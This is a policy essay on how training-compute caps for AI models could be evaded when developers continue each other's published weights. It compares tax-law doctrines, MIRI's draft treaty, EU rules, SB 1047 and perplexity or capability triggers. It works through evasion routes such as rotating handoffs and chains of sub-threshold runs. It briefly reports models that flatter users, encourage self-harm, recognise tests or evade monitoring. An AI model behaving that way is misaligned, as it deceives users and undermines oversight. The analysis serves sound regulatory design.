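Tax investigators were less careful. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the US tax service's inspector general (TIGTA), examined a sample of structuring investigations. Of the 278 where auditors could determine the source of the money, 91% involved legally obtained money. Agents mostly relied on the pattern of transactions to justify seizures and questioned the owners only afterward. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and in most of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked them.

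This doesn't prove that the owners were innocent, because structuring is illegal even with legally earned money. But the seizures were supposed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and they mostly took money from restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops. In 2014 the tax service changed its policy to stop seizing legally earned money except in unusual cases, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

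Publishing a model trained with 95% of the compute cap is similar to making a $9,900 cash deposit when banks must report those over $10,000, because the amount alone doesn't prove an intent to avoid the rule. A regulator who finds intent hard to prove will be tempted to treat closeness to the cap as proof, and would then mainly be penalizing developers for publishing the best model they could lawfully make.

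### Steps that courts add together

American tax law has a different approach, the step-transaction doctrine, which goes back to the 1930s. If a taxpayer goes from A to D by way of B and C just to save tax, a court can ignore the detour and tax the direct route. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes three tests that courts use:

- **End result.** The steps were parts of a single transaction that the parties intended from the outset. The government has to prove an agreement or understanding between them.
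- **Interdependence.** One step would have been pointless without the others.
- **Binding commitment.** When the first step happened, someone was already legally bound to take the later ones.

Vasquez (2008), a lawyer in the US tax service's Office of Chief Counsel, thinks meeting any one of the tests is enough. Courts seldom use the binding-commitment test. According to the tax law firm Wood LLP, the US Tax Court has said that insisting on this test would make the doctrine ineffective, because careful taxpayers would avoid committing themselves.

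The evidence is mostly contracts, memos and dates, and the government has a mixed record. It won against a company that sold a subsidiary and bought back nearly all of the subsidiary's assets, because the terms of the two deals made them depend on each other. It lost against a taxpayer who formed a company and later exchanged its shares for those of a public company, because he was still negotiating with the public company when he formed his own. In *Esmark* (1988) it lost even though the taxpayer had an overall plan to reduce its taxes, because each step had permanent economic consequences.

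A handoff would meet the end-result test if a regulator could prove the understanding between A and B. A hopeful release would probably fail all three tests. A has no understanding with anyone, nobody is bound to continue the training, and publishing a good model serves a purpose even if nobody trains it further, since many people will use it as it is. The reasoning in *Esmark* would also help A, because publishing weights has more permanent consequences than most business decisions.

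Courts can be tougher under a related doctrine that disregards transactions with no economic substance apart from the tax saving. In April 2026, the telecoms company Liberty Global lost its appeal for a $110 million tax refund (Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test*, 2026). Two of the three judges examined its restructuring as a whole, even though some of the steps might have been ordinary business transactions by themselves (Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*). The full court declined to rehear the case in August, though three judges voted to rehear it (Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). But this was one company's internal plan, so the court didn't have to decide whether strangers were working together.

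The principal-purpose test in tax treaties doesn't require an agreement between parties either. The OECD has promoted it since the 2010s to stop companies from routing income through a country just to benefit from its treaties. A tax authority can refuse a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax on dividends, if it is reasonable to conclude from all the facts that getting the benefit was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by showing that it fits the treaty's aims. Tax authorities and courts typically look at whether the intermediary company has any staff, makes any decisions or keeps any of the money. Most treaties with the test have applied it only since about 2019, and courts have decided few cases, so it is too early to say how well it works.

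### A purpose test for published weights

For model weights, the treaty test looks like the best of these to copy. It can apply to A alone, it asks what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts, and the sanction is losing a benefit. Here the benefit would be the right of downstream developers to start from zero. A rule that combined it with the other safeguards might go as follows:

1. A shares a ledger with any company under common control with it, and with anyone who trains the model under contract with A or with A's money. Nobody has to prove purpose.
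2. A developer's own compute from the previous two years counts whenever it reappears, even inside a model that somebody else has since continued and published.
3. If it is reasonable to conclude that one of A's main purposes in publishing was to have others train the model past the cap, A is liable. From the day the regulator announces this, the weights carry their 0.95 units for everyone.

The last sentence protects B. B may not have known what A was doing, so it shouldn't be liable for what it did before the announcement, but it shouldn't be able to continue afterwards either.

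For the third part, an investigator would start with contracts, including ones that don't mention training. A might have promised to buy B's finished model, or to share revenue from it. Minority shareholdings, shared investors and gifts of computing time would also be relevant, even where they don't satisfy the first part.

Under a high cap, the date when B reserved its computing could be very revealing. If the cap is 10^27 FLOP, B needs nearly a billion dollars of computing at MIRI's price to add 0.95 units. Reserving it before A announced the model would be a reason to ask B what it was planning to train. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same share costs less than a million dollars, and B could rent the chips after reading about the release.

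Publishing the optimiser state and training data with the weights also suggests that A expected others to continue training. In common training programs, the optimiser state includes two extra numbers for each weight, which record how it has been changing. These make it easier to resume training smoothly but are useless for just running the model. But such a release doesn't show that A wanted others to pass the cap. The Allen Institute for AI publishes data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models so that other researchers can study how training works, and a test that treated this as proof of planned avoidance would mostly hurt open science.

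Better evidence would be something that A had no reason to do unless somebody was going to continue training the model. Developers normally make smaller weight adjustments towards the end of training, which noticeably improves the model. If A skipped this and published only the unfinished version, it gave up quality for a model that is easier to continue training. An internal plan in which the 0.95-unit release is the first half of a 1.90-unit model would be even better evidence.

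Article V of MIRI's draft treaty bars governments from breaking up, hiding or reassigning clusters of chips to escape the monitoring rules, and bars anyone from rotating small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Article IV, which limits training runs, has no similar wording about dividing a model's training between developers. Scher and colleagues do require inspectors to approve medium-sized runs in advance, and an inspector who spotted a handoff could refuse. They also presume that unauthorised development in breach of the limits is aimed at superintelligence. But this presumption applies only after someone has broken a limit, and a handoff is designed to keep every developer within the limits. A sentence in Article IV modelled on Article V would at least make clear that dividing up the training is a violation.

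### Cooperation without agreement

Suppose A and B are rivals who never communicate. A publishes a model trained with 0.95 times the compute cap. B continues training it to a total of 1.90 times the cap and publishes the result. A then continues B's model to 2.85. Each gains from the other's work and can see that the arrangement will last as long as both keep publishing, so neither needs to propose it.

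Under the safeguards that Casper and colleagues suggest, A's second turn starts from zero, because the look-back covers only what the same developer released and A is downloading B's model. The second part of the draft rule still counts A's original 0.95 units, because they went into training B's model. If A begins again within two years, it has only 0.05 units left.

A larger group of developers could still get around this by taking turns. If each turn lasts a little over six months, five companies can train the model in rotation, and each company's earlier compute will fall outside the two-year window by the time its next turn starts. When the first company starts again, the model has already had 4.75 units of training.

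A regulator who wanted to stop these companies would have to show that they meant to avoid the cap, and would have little evidence because there are no contracts, payments or messages between them. Any sensible developer starts from the best open model, and each company can give the usual reasons for publishing, such as attracting engineers, selling cloud services or undercutting a competitor. American competition law has had the same difficulty with companies that match each other's prices without talking. Parallel behaviour by itself doesn't prove an illegal agreement, so courts look for further evidence, such as a company doing something that would make sense only if the others went along with it.

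Developers would also learn what to avoid. The Tax Adviser tells taxpayers to give each step its own business purpose and to have no understanding with the other parties about the result, and it warns that steps close together in time look more like one transaction. A's lawyers could give much the same advice about publishing weights. A developer that only has to publish and wait could follow it easily, while two companies that need to coordinate a billion-dollar training run would find it hard.

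## The case for limiting each continuation separately

Governments could also deal with companies that take turns by limiting how much training anyone may add to existing weights, regardless of who trained them before or why. No law can take back a model once it is public, but new training still needs chips, electricity and time, and governments have some control over those.

Suppose the cap stays at 1 unit, and nobody may add more than 0.10 units to an existing model. B can then train A's model from 0.95 to 1.05 units. An inherited ledger would have stopped B at 1.00, and a fresh ledger would have let it reach 1.95. The finished model is slightly over the cap, but an inspector only has to check B's chips, as under a fresh ledger. Nobody has to prove that A and B coordinated, because coordinating would gain them so little.

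The trouble starts when a third developer adds another 0.10.

### MIRI's limit on post-training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the clearest example of such a limit. Alongside the cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs, Article IV bans any post-training run above 10^23. Smaller runs still need approval if they exceed 10^22.

Article II defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights by gradient-based or other learning methods. Post-training is any run that comes after a model's pre-training, and it also includes all training of models created before the agreement took effect. Without this second provision, someone could resume training Llama 3.1 405B on web text, call this pre-training, and claim the larger allowance.

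Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for treating old models this way. Developers have already published the weights of many models above 10^24 FLOP, so governments can't stop people from using these models. But Scher and colleagues think it is still "feasible to prevent large modifications to them via post-training".

An addition of 10^23 FLOP is small for the best-known open models. It equals 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, 2% of gpt-oss-120B's and less than 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's. At the compute price used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it costs about $100,000, which is more than most fine-tuning needs. The treaty's technical body could also authorise larger runs for medical technology and a few other uses. MIRI argues for the 10^24 threshold at some length but doesn't explain why the limit on additions should be a tenth of that.

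The draft is less clear about new models. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the definition of post-training covers new models too. Suppose A trains a new model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and publishes it. If B's run counts as post-training, B can add 10^23 FLOP. But B could argue that A stopped partway through pre-training and that B is only finishing it. The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises the weights on large datasets, before any specialised adaptation, so the argument isn't absurd. If it were accepted, B could add up to 10^24 FLOP, bringing the model's total to nearly twice the cap.

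The drafters could fix this by extending their rule for old models to any run that starts from somebody else's weights. They probably shouldn't extend it to every run that starts from trained weights, because developers routinely pause and resume their own runs.

### Ten runs at the limit

Article IV limits each run and doesn't mention the sum. Ten successive post-training runs at the limit add

10 × 10^23 = 10^24 FLOP,

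which is as much as the draft allows for training a whole new model. Ten developers could do one run each, or one developer could do all ten. This is presumably an oversight, since Scher and colleagues describe their aim as restricting total training FLOP. But their definitions don't say when one run ends and the next begins.

The approval requirement could still stop the chain, because a run of 10^23 FLOP is ten times the threshold at which it applies. Before each run, the government concerned must send the treaty's technical body all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

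Anyone attempting the chain therefore has to apply ten times. The training code has to load the starting weights, and the inspectors can ask for more documents, so they should be able to find out that each run begins where the last one ended, and a single suspicious inspector from either country can end the chain.

But the draft doesn't tell inspectors to add up the runs, and it doesn't set a total at which they should refuse. It tells them to check that the code uses only training techniques from an approved list, and it lets the technical body deny a run if the body doesn't get enough access to the data. All ten runs could pass both tests, and an inspector could approve them without breaking the rules. It would be safer for Article IV to require inspectors to add up the runs, because some may not think to do it themselves.

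Approval also doesn't help below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody has to report anything. A hundred runs in sequence, each just under that threshold, would add almost 10^24 FLOP. Each run would take about a week on 16 H100s, so one small cluster would need around two years for all of them. A hundred people could also train separate copies in parallel, and someone else could average the weights. Averaging probably doesn't count as a training run under the draft, since it involves no learning or search, but it would probably improve the model much less than a hundred runs in sequence.

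If chains of small runs became common, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that.

### A third of which model?

The European Union's one-third rule also applies to each continuation separately, but it assigns duties instead of capping training. A developer that passes the one-third mark in the European Commission's guidelines becomes the provider of the modified model. It can keep training for as long as it likes, but it must take on some of the original provider's duties, such as documenting the changes and publishing a summary of the new training data. If the original model was already classified as having systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks of its own version.

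The Commission expects an addition this large to change the model significantly. The modifier will also have used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions, and the original provider couldn't have foreseen how the risks would change. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the test, which it calls mainly forward-looking.

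It chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with a billion weights and 6 × 10^23 for one with 100 billion. A fixed limit between those figures would make only the developer who modified the larger model a provider, though both had used the same data.

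This is a good argument for a limit that grows with the number of weights. But training compute also depends on how much text the original developer used. If one of two equally large models was trained on ten times as much text, its modifiers get ten times the allowance. A heavily trained model may take more new text to change, but the Commission doesn't argue this.

A modifier also can't apply a fractional limit if it can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission then sets the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP. If A trained its model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and B can't estimate the compute A kept secret, B's limit falls from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is nearly a hundred times stricter.

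The guidelines don't explain which model is the "original" once several people have modified it. If it is whichever model the latest developer downloaded, each developer can add just under a third of a growing total. Eight in a row multiply the compute by almost

(4/3)^8 ≈ 9.99.

Starting from 0.95 units, the model reaches about 9.49 units without any of the eight developers becoming a provider. A ninth developer that added more than a third would become a provider and would then have to count all the earlier compute.

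The steps grow with the model. The first developer adds 0.32 units and the eighth adds 2.37. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the eighth step is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire training run of GPT-4. A regulator is unlikely to overlook a company that can afford this. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller addition had changed the model enough.

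The chain grows more slowly under another reading. A modifier that stays under a third doesn't become the provider of a new model, so one could say that A's model is still the original, however many people have worked on it. Each developer could then add at most 0.32 units, and eight of them would reach 3.48, but their additions still wouldn't be counted together.

### Two American rules that failed

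California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Below that threshold, the result would generally have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it didn't pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

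This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a modified model, at least when the original is covered. But A's model, at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, is not covered. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative, so B could add another 9.5 × 10^25 operations to A's model without that counting as fine-tuning.

California might have replied that the bill covered B's finished model because training it took 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The bill didn't say whether operations by an earlier, unrelated developer counted. It did define a person to include a group acting in concert, as New York's later law does, so it was more likely to cover a planned handoff than a release made in the hope that someone else would continue training.

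Even for covered models, the limit applied to each round of fine-tuning separately. Four developers in a row could each add just under 3 × 10^25 operations and together more than double the training compute of a model that started at 10^26. The cost test would also have weakened the limit as computing became cheaper. At MIRI's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so if the price fell to just under a third of that, a developer could exceed the limit in operations and still spend less than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but the bill fixed the dollar amount except for inflation adjustments.

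The bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a version that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, because cheap modifications are the ones original developers most need to anticipate.

The other rule came from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Published weights were exempt because American export law generally doesn't control published technology.

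That exemption created a loophole, since a company could download an open model, train it much further, and say that the result was merely derived from something public. BIS therefore limited how much further training a company could do before the exemption stopped applying. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, the limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

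If A's model at 9.5 × 10^25 were the most advanced one, 25% of its compute would be slightly less than 2.4 × 10^25, so the fixed figure would apply. B could add 2.5 × 10^25 and export the resulting weights without a licence, even though the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. If B added 9.5 × 10^25 and kept the weights closed, it would need a licence to export them.

But B could avoid the licence by publishing its model, however much training it had added. The next company could then start from B's model with a new allowance. Exempting published models makes some sense for an export rule, since restricting the export of something anyone can download achieves little. Under a cap, the exemption would be perverse, because publication lets the chain continue. The allowance would also have grown with the models. Once the best open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, anyone could add 10^26 to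 an open model, which is the same amount that made a closed model subject to control.

Elsewhere, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set a simpler limit for companies that wanted blanket permission to install advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Outside a list of close allies, these companies could not train controlled models without authorisation, but they could fine-tune one with up to 25% of the original model's training operations. This limit is at least relative to the original model, although the wording leaves unclear whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together. The conditions explicitly did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights.

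BIS later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule's licence requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Neither American limit therefore provides evidence of how developers would have behaved under it.

### Adding up the additions

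The most important repair is a running total. The table starts from A's model at 0.95 and assumes that each developer adds as much as it can. The fixed limit is 0.10 units, the same proportion of the cap as in MIRI's draft.

| Limit on additions | After one developer | After eight |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the previous model, each developer separately | 1.27 | 9.49 |
| A third of the first model, each developer separately | 1.27 | 3.48 |
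| A third of the first model, running total | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.10 units, each developer separately | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 0.10 units, running total | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Setting each continuation's compute limit relative to the first model keeps the limit from growing with each continuation, but developers can still add continuations indefinitely. Preventing that requires a cap on the total training compute used across the whole chain.

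A running total is an inherited ledger that leaves out the base model's training compute. This removes much of the record-keeping problem, because nobody has to reconstruct how an old or anonymous model was trained. The count starts at zero when a model is published, or when the rule takes effect if the model predates it. Developers would still have to publish how much compute they add, as they would under an inherited ledger that exempted small additions.

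Each copy of the weights should have its own total, which includes all the training that went into it. If B and C separately continue A's model, each can add 0.10 units, because neither copy contains the other's training. If C starts from B's version, C can add only what B left unused. A hospital that downloads B's version might therefore be unable to fine-tune it at all. It could use A's original instead, but it would lose B's improvements. Developers who wanted others to adapt their models would therefore have a reason to leave some of the allowance unused.

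With a running total, inspectors under MIRI's draft could address the ten-run problem simply by asking for the history of additions and refusing any run that took the sum past 10^23. They would still miss runs below 10^22 unless someone reported them. A chain of strangers would leave traces, because each has to publish its version for the next to find, and a regulator can look on the same websites. A single company doing the small runs in private would be harder to catch. The draft could require a developer to count all its runs on the same weights as one, so that the second or third would need approval, but inspectors would still have to find out that the runs had happened.

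Whether the limit should be a fixed amount or a fraction of the original model's training compute depends on what the rule is for. The Commission wants to know who is responsible for the model, and a fraction is a reasonable measure of how much of the model is the modifier's own work. Under a cap, however, a fraction allows the largest additions to the models that most need watching. A third of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B would be over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's cap for an entirely new model. A fixed limit allows the same addition to every model. People could multiply a tiny model's compute many times over, but the result would still be far below the cap.

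A fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If compute requirements keep falling threefold each year, a run of 10^23 FLOP two years from now will match one that uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP and restricting research into better ones. A country that adopted the limit without those restrictions would have to keep lowering it.

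Special treatment for old models also gives developers a reason to hurry. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after it published the draft. A company that expected the agreement could train the largest model it could afford and publish it the day before the agreement took effect. Anyone could then use the model and add 10^23 FLOP of training to it. Negotiators could discourage this by setting an earlier cut-off date, such as the day they announced the talks, and banning further training of any newer model above the cap, but the weights would still be public and people would still use them.

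## The case for testing capabilities instead of counting compute

Training compute is only a stand-in for what people are worried about, so a compute limit has to keep falling as training methods improve. A capability trigger applies to what the model can do, however much compute went into it. For example, a law could forbid any model that can run AI research without human help.

Under such a rule, A and B gain nothing by splitting the training. If the 1.90-unit model can do something forbidden, it is illegal, and a regulator doesn't need to know who did which part or whether they had an agreement. The rule also settles cases where different ways of counting compute give different totals. Aguirre counts B's student network, trained with 0.30 units on A's outputs, as 1.25 units, while the European Commission counts it as little more than 0.30. Under a capability rule, the network would be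 tested like any other model.

Under a capability test, a developer could still release a model just below the threshold and hope that someone else trains it further. But whoever trains it past the threshold would break the rule, just as they would if the compute already spent on the model counted toward their total. The regulator could establish the violation by testing the model, without any training records.

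### What a compute count misses

The best-known early critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon apply to the wrong models. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a cap, cites Hooker on the points that compute is a rough proxy, that the effects of post-training are uncertain, and that it is ambiguous how to count compute.

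Later critics had more evidence about post-training. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that most AI laws assume more advanced models come from larger pre-training runs. Caputo also thought pre-training might be "hitting a wall". That has turned out wrong at least at OpenAI, where pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, which supports the rest of Caputo's argument.

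The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind who compared GPT-4o with o1 say that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend compute on reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and most rules don't count that compute. Software can also improve a model without extra training, as Anthropic's Claude Code does by connecting a model to tools that make it much better at programming. The researchers would still use compute to choose which models to examine, but would add tests of what those models can do.

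Software is also a problem for capability triggers, because a set of weights doesn't have one fixed level of ability. A model could test below the trigger in January and above it in June because somebody had written better tools for it. A regulator would have to specify which tools the model gets during the test and how long it may think.

### Europe's power to designate models

European law already has a capability rule alongside its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model above the threshold is only presumed to have such capabilities. Its provider can argue that it lacks them, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

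Suppose A publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and B adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of very effective reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate B's model if it rivals the best models. B couldn't avoid the resulting duties by publishing the weights, because the exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

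But if B adds less than a third of A's compute, B normally isn't a provider. Unless the Commission made an exception, it might then want to designate a model but have no obvious company to put the duties on.

Designation also depends on the Commission noticing the model. A provider that crosses the compute threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but a small developer may not realise that its model matches the most advanced ones. The standard also rises as those models improve. That makes sense for deciding who gets extra paperwork, but not for a ban, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a stronger one exists.

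### When a modified model becomes a new one

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how much a modification changes a model. It would test the original and modified versions and score each in four broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists these as attention and scanning; comprehension and composition; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

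The distance between the two versions is the sum of the absolute changes:

d = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|.

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, and each of four developers in turn raises every score by 0.1, which moves the model by 0.4. If the regulator compares each version with the one before it, none counts as new. Compared with A's original, the distances are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so the third developer's version exceeds the threshold. As with the one-third rule, the regulator has to compare each version with the first model.

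The measure is better at identifying whether a model is new than whether it is dangerous. It treats a loss of ability like a gain, so it would classify A's model as new if another developer badly damaged it. A capability trigger should count only gains. The four areas are also too broad to detect a narrow change, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. B could make a model much better at designing pathogens without changing its general reasoning score much.

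Their alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question. The measure, called CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show by chance. Identical and fully confident models score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. A regulator could use questions about one dangerous subject and look for a low score. But the new model might answer every easy question as before and differ only on the hardest ones, where it had improved enormously. The similarity could then stay fairly high despite a large gain in ability.

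Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they consider a policy choice, and they didn't try the measure on any modified models. They describe how researchers could do so by varying one kind of modification, such as the amount of fine-tuning, and checking whether it predicts the change in scores. A companion report by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did apply the scoring method to existing models, but to decide which ones count as general-purpose. The European Commission (2025) says it drew on this research for its guidelines, which use a fraction of compute to decide when a modifier becomes a provider.

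### A limit on prediction error

In November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, notes that they pointed to perplexity for measuring progress. Perplexity is a measure that falls between compute and capability. Downes, who writes about education technology, thinks that limits that keep evolving are not limits.

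Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers take text that the model hasn't seen, look up the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

This is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

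OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and he expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

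If developer B continues pre-training a model that A released, a limit on loss would cover both developers' training without anyone having to keep records. If B's training improves the model's predictions, the loss falls, whoever trained it before. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so a regulator wouldn't have to keep adjusting the limit for them. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a staff member at the AI evaluator METR, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. With open weights, an inspector could download the model and measure its loss on secret text without asking A or B for anything.

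Log-perplexity is hard to compare between developers, though, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's log-probabilities for the whole passage add up to −100. If one model splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.71 and 0.50. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the result would still depend on the text.

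A may also publish only the post-trained version of its model, and an inspector can't use that version to measure the loss the model had before post-training. Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because it trains the model to answer questions instead.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

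Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o has an overall capability score of 127 and o1 has 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Developers could also cheat by changing training in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that developers could use the time below the limit to find better training methods.

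This matters more once a model is public. A could publish a base model exactly at the limit, and B could add any amount of reinforcement learning without lowering the loss. A could also skip the small weight adjustments at the end of pre-training, leaving the loss higher than necessary, and B could then lower it with little compute.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that rate held under a cap on perplexity, the cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if developers could improve their models only through post-training and put all their effort into it.

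Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would catch B's reinforcement learning, but only if somebody tests B's model. OpenAI's proposal relies on developers making a commitment, and B may never have made one.

### When the test comes too late

The main objection to relying on capability tests is that "we can only know the capabilities of an AI after it is trained", which may be too late. This is MIRI's reason for capping compute. A developer could pass a capability limit without noticing, but is unlikely to pass a compute cap by accident. MIRI also doubts that current tests are good enough, because they often don't resemble real use or bring out everything a model can do.

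One answer is for B to pause training after every 0.05 units, run the tests, and give up if the scores come too close to the limit. This would work for abilities that improve gradually and that somebody has thought to test. But scaling laws predict loss, and nobody can reliably infer a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki, who is more optimistic about measurement than MIRI, doesn't know what the next important abilities will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes a good result less reassuring.

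Publication makes a late result much worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It couldn't have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out. (Casper also led the accounting proposal behind the fresh ledger.)

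It is also unclear who should run the test. A can't test B's model, because it doesn't exist yet when A publishes. B might be anonymous, or might be a small group with no access to the tests, since evaluators have good reason to keep questions about weapons secret. A regulator can test B's model once it finds it, but if B has published the model, everyone else can get it too. If B's model came from a long series of modifications in several countries, it may also be hard to tell who added the dangerous ability.

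A capability trigger therefore removes the reason for the handoff only for developers who expect to be held responsible for the finished model. A company that wants to sell access to the model will care a lot about the rule. Someone who just wants the model to exist, or to use it privately, can ignore the rule until someone finds them.

### Testing what a model could become

If nobody can rely on whoever continues the training to run the test, the original developer could run it before releasing the weights. It would train its own model further, as a determined outsider might, and test the result. It would release the original weights only if the further-trained version also passed.

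OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Eric Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where it had to find and exploit software flaws.

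The resulting models were still worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

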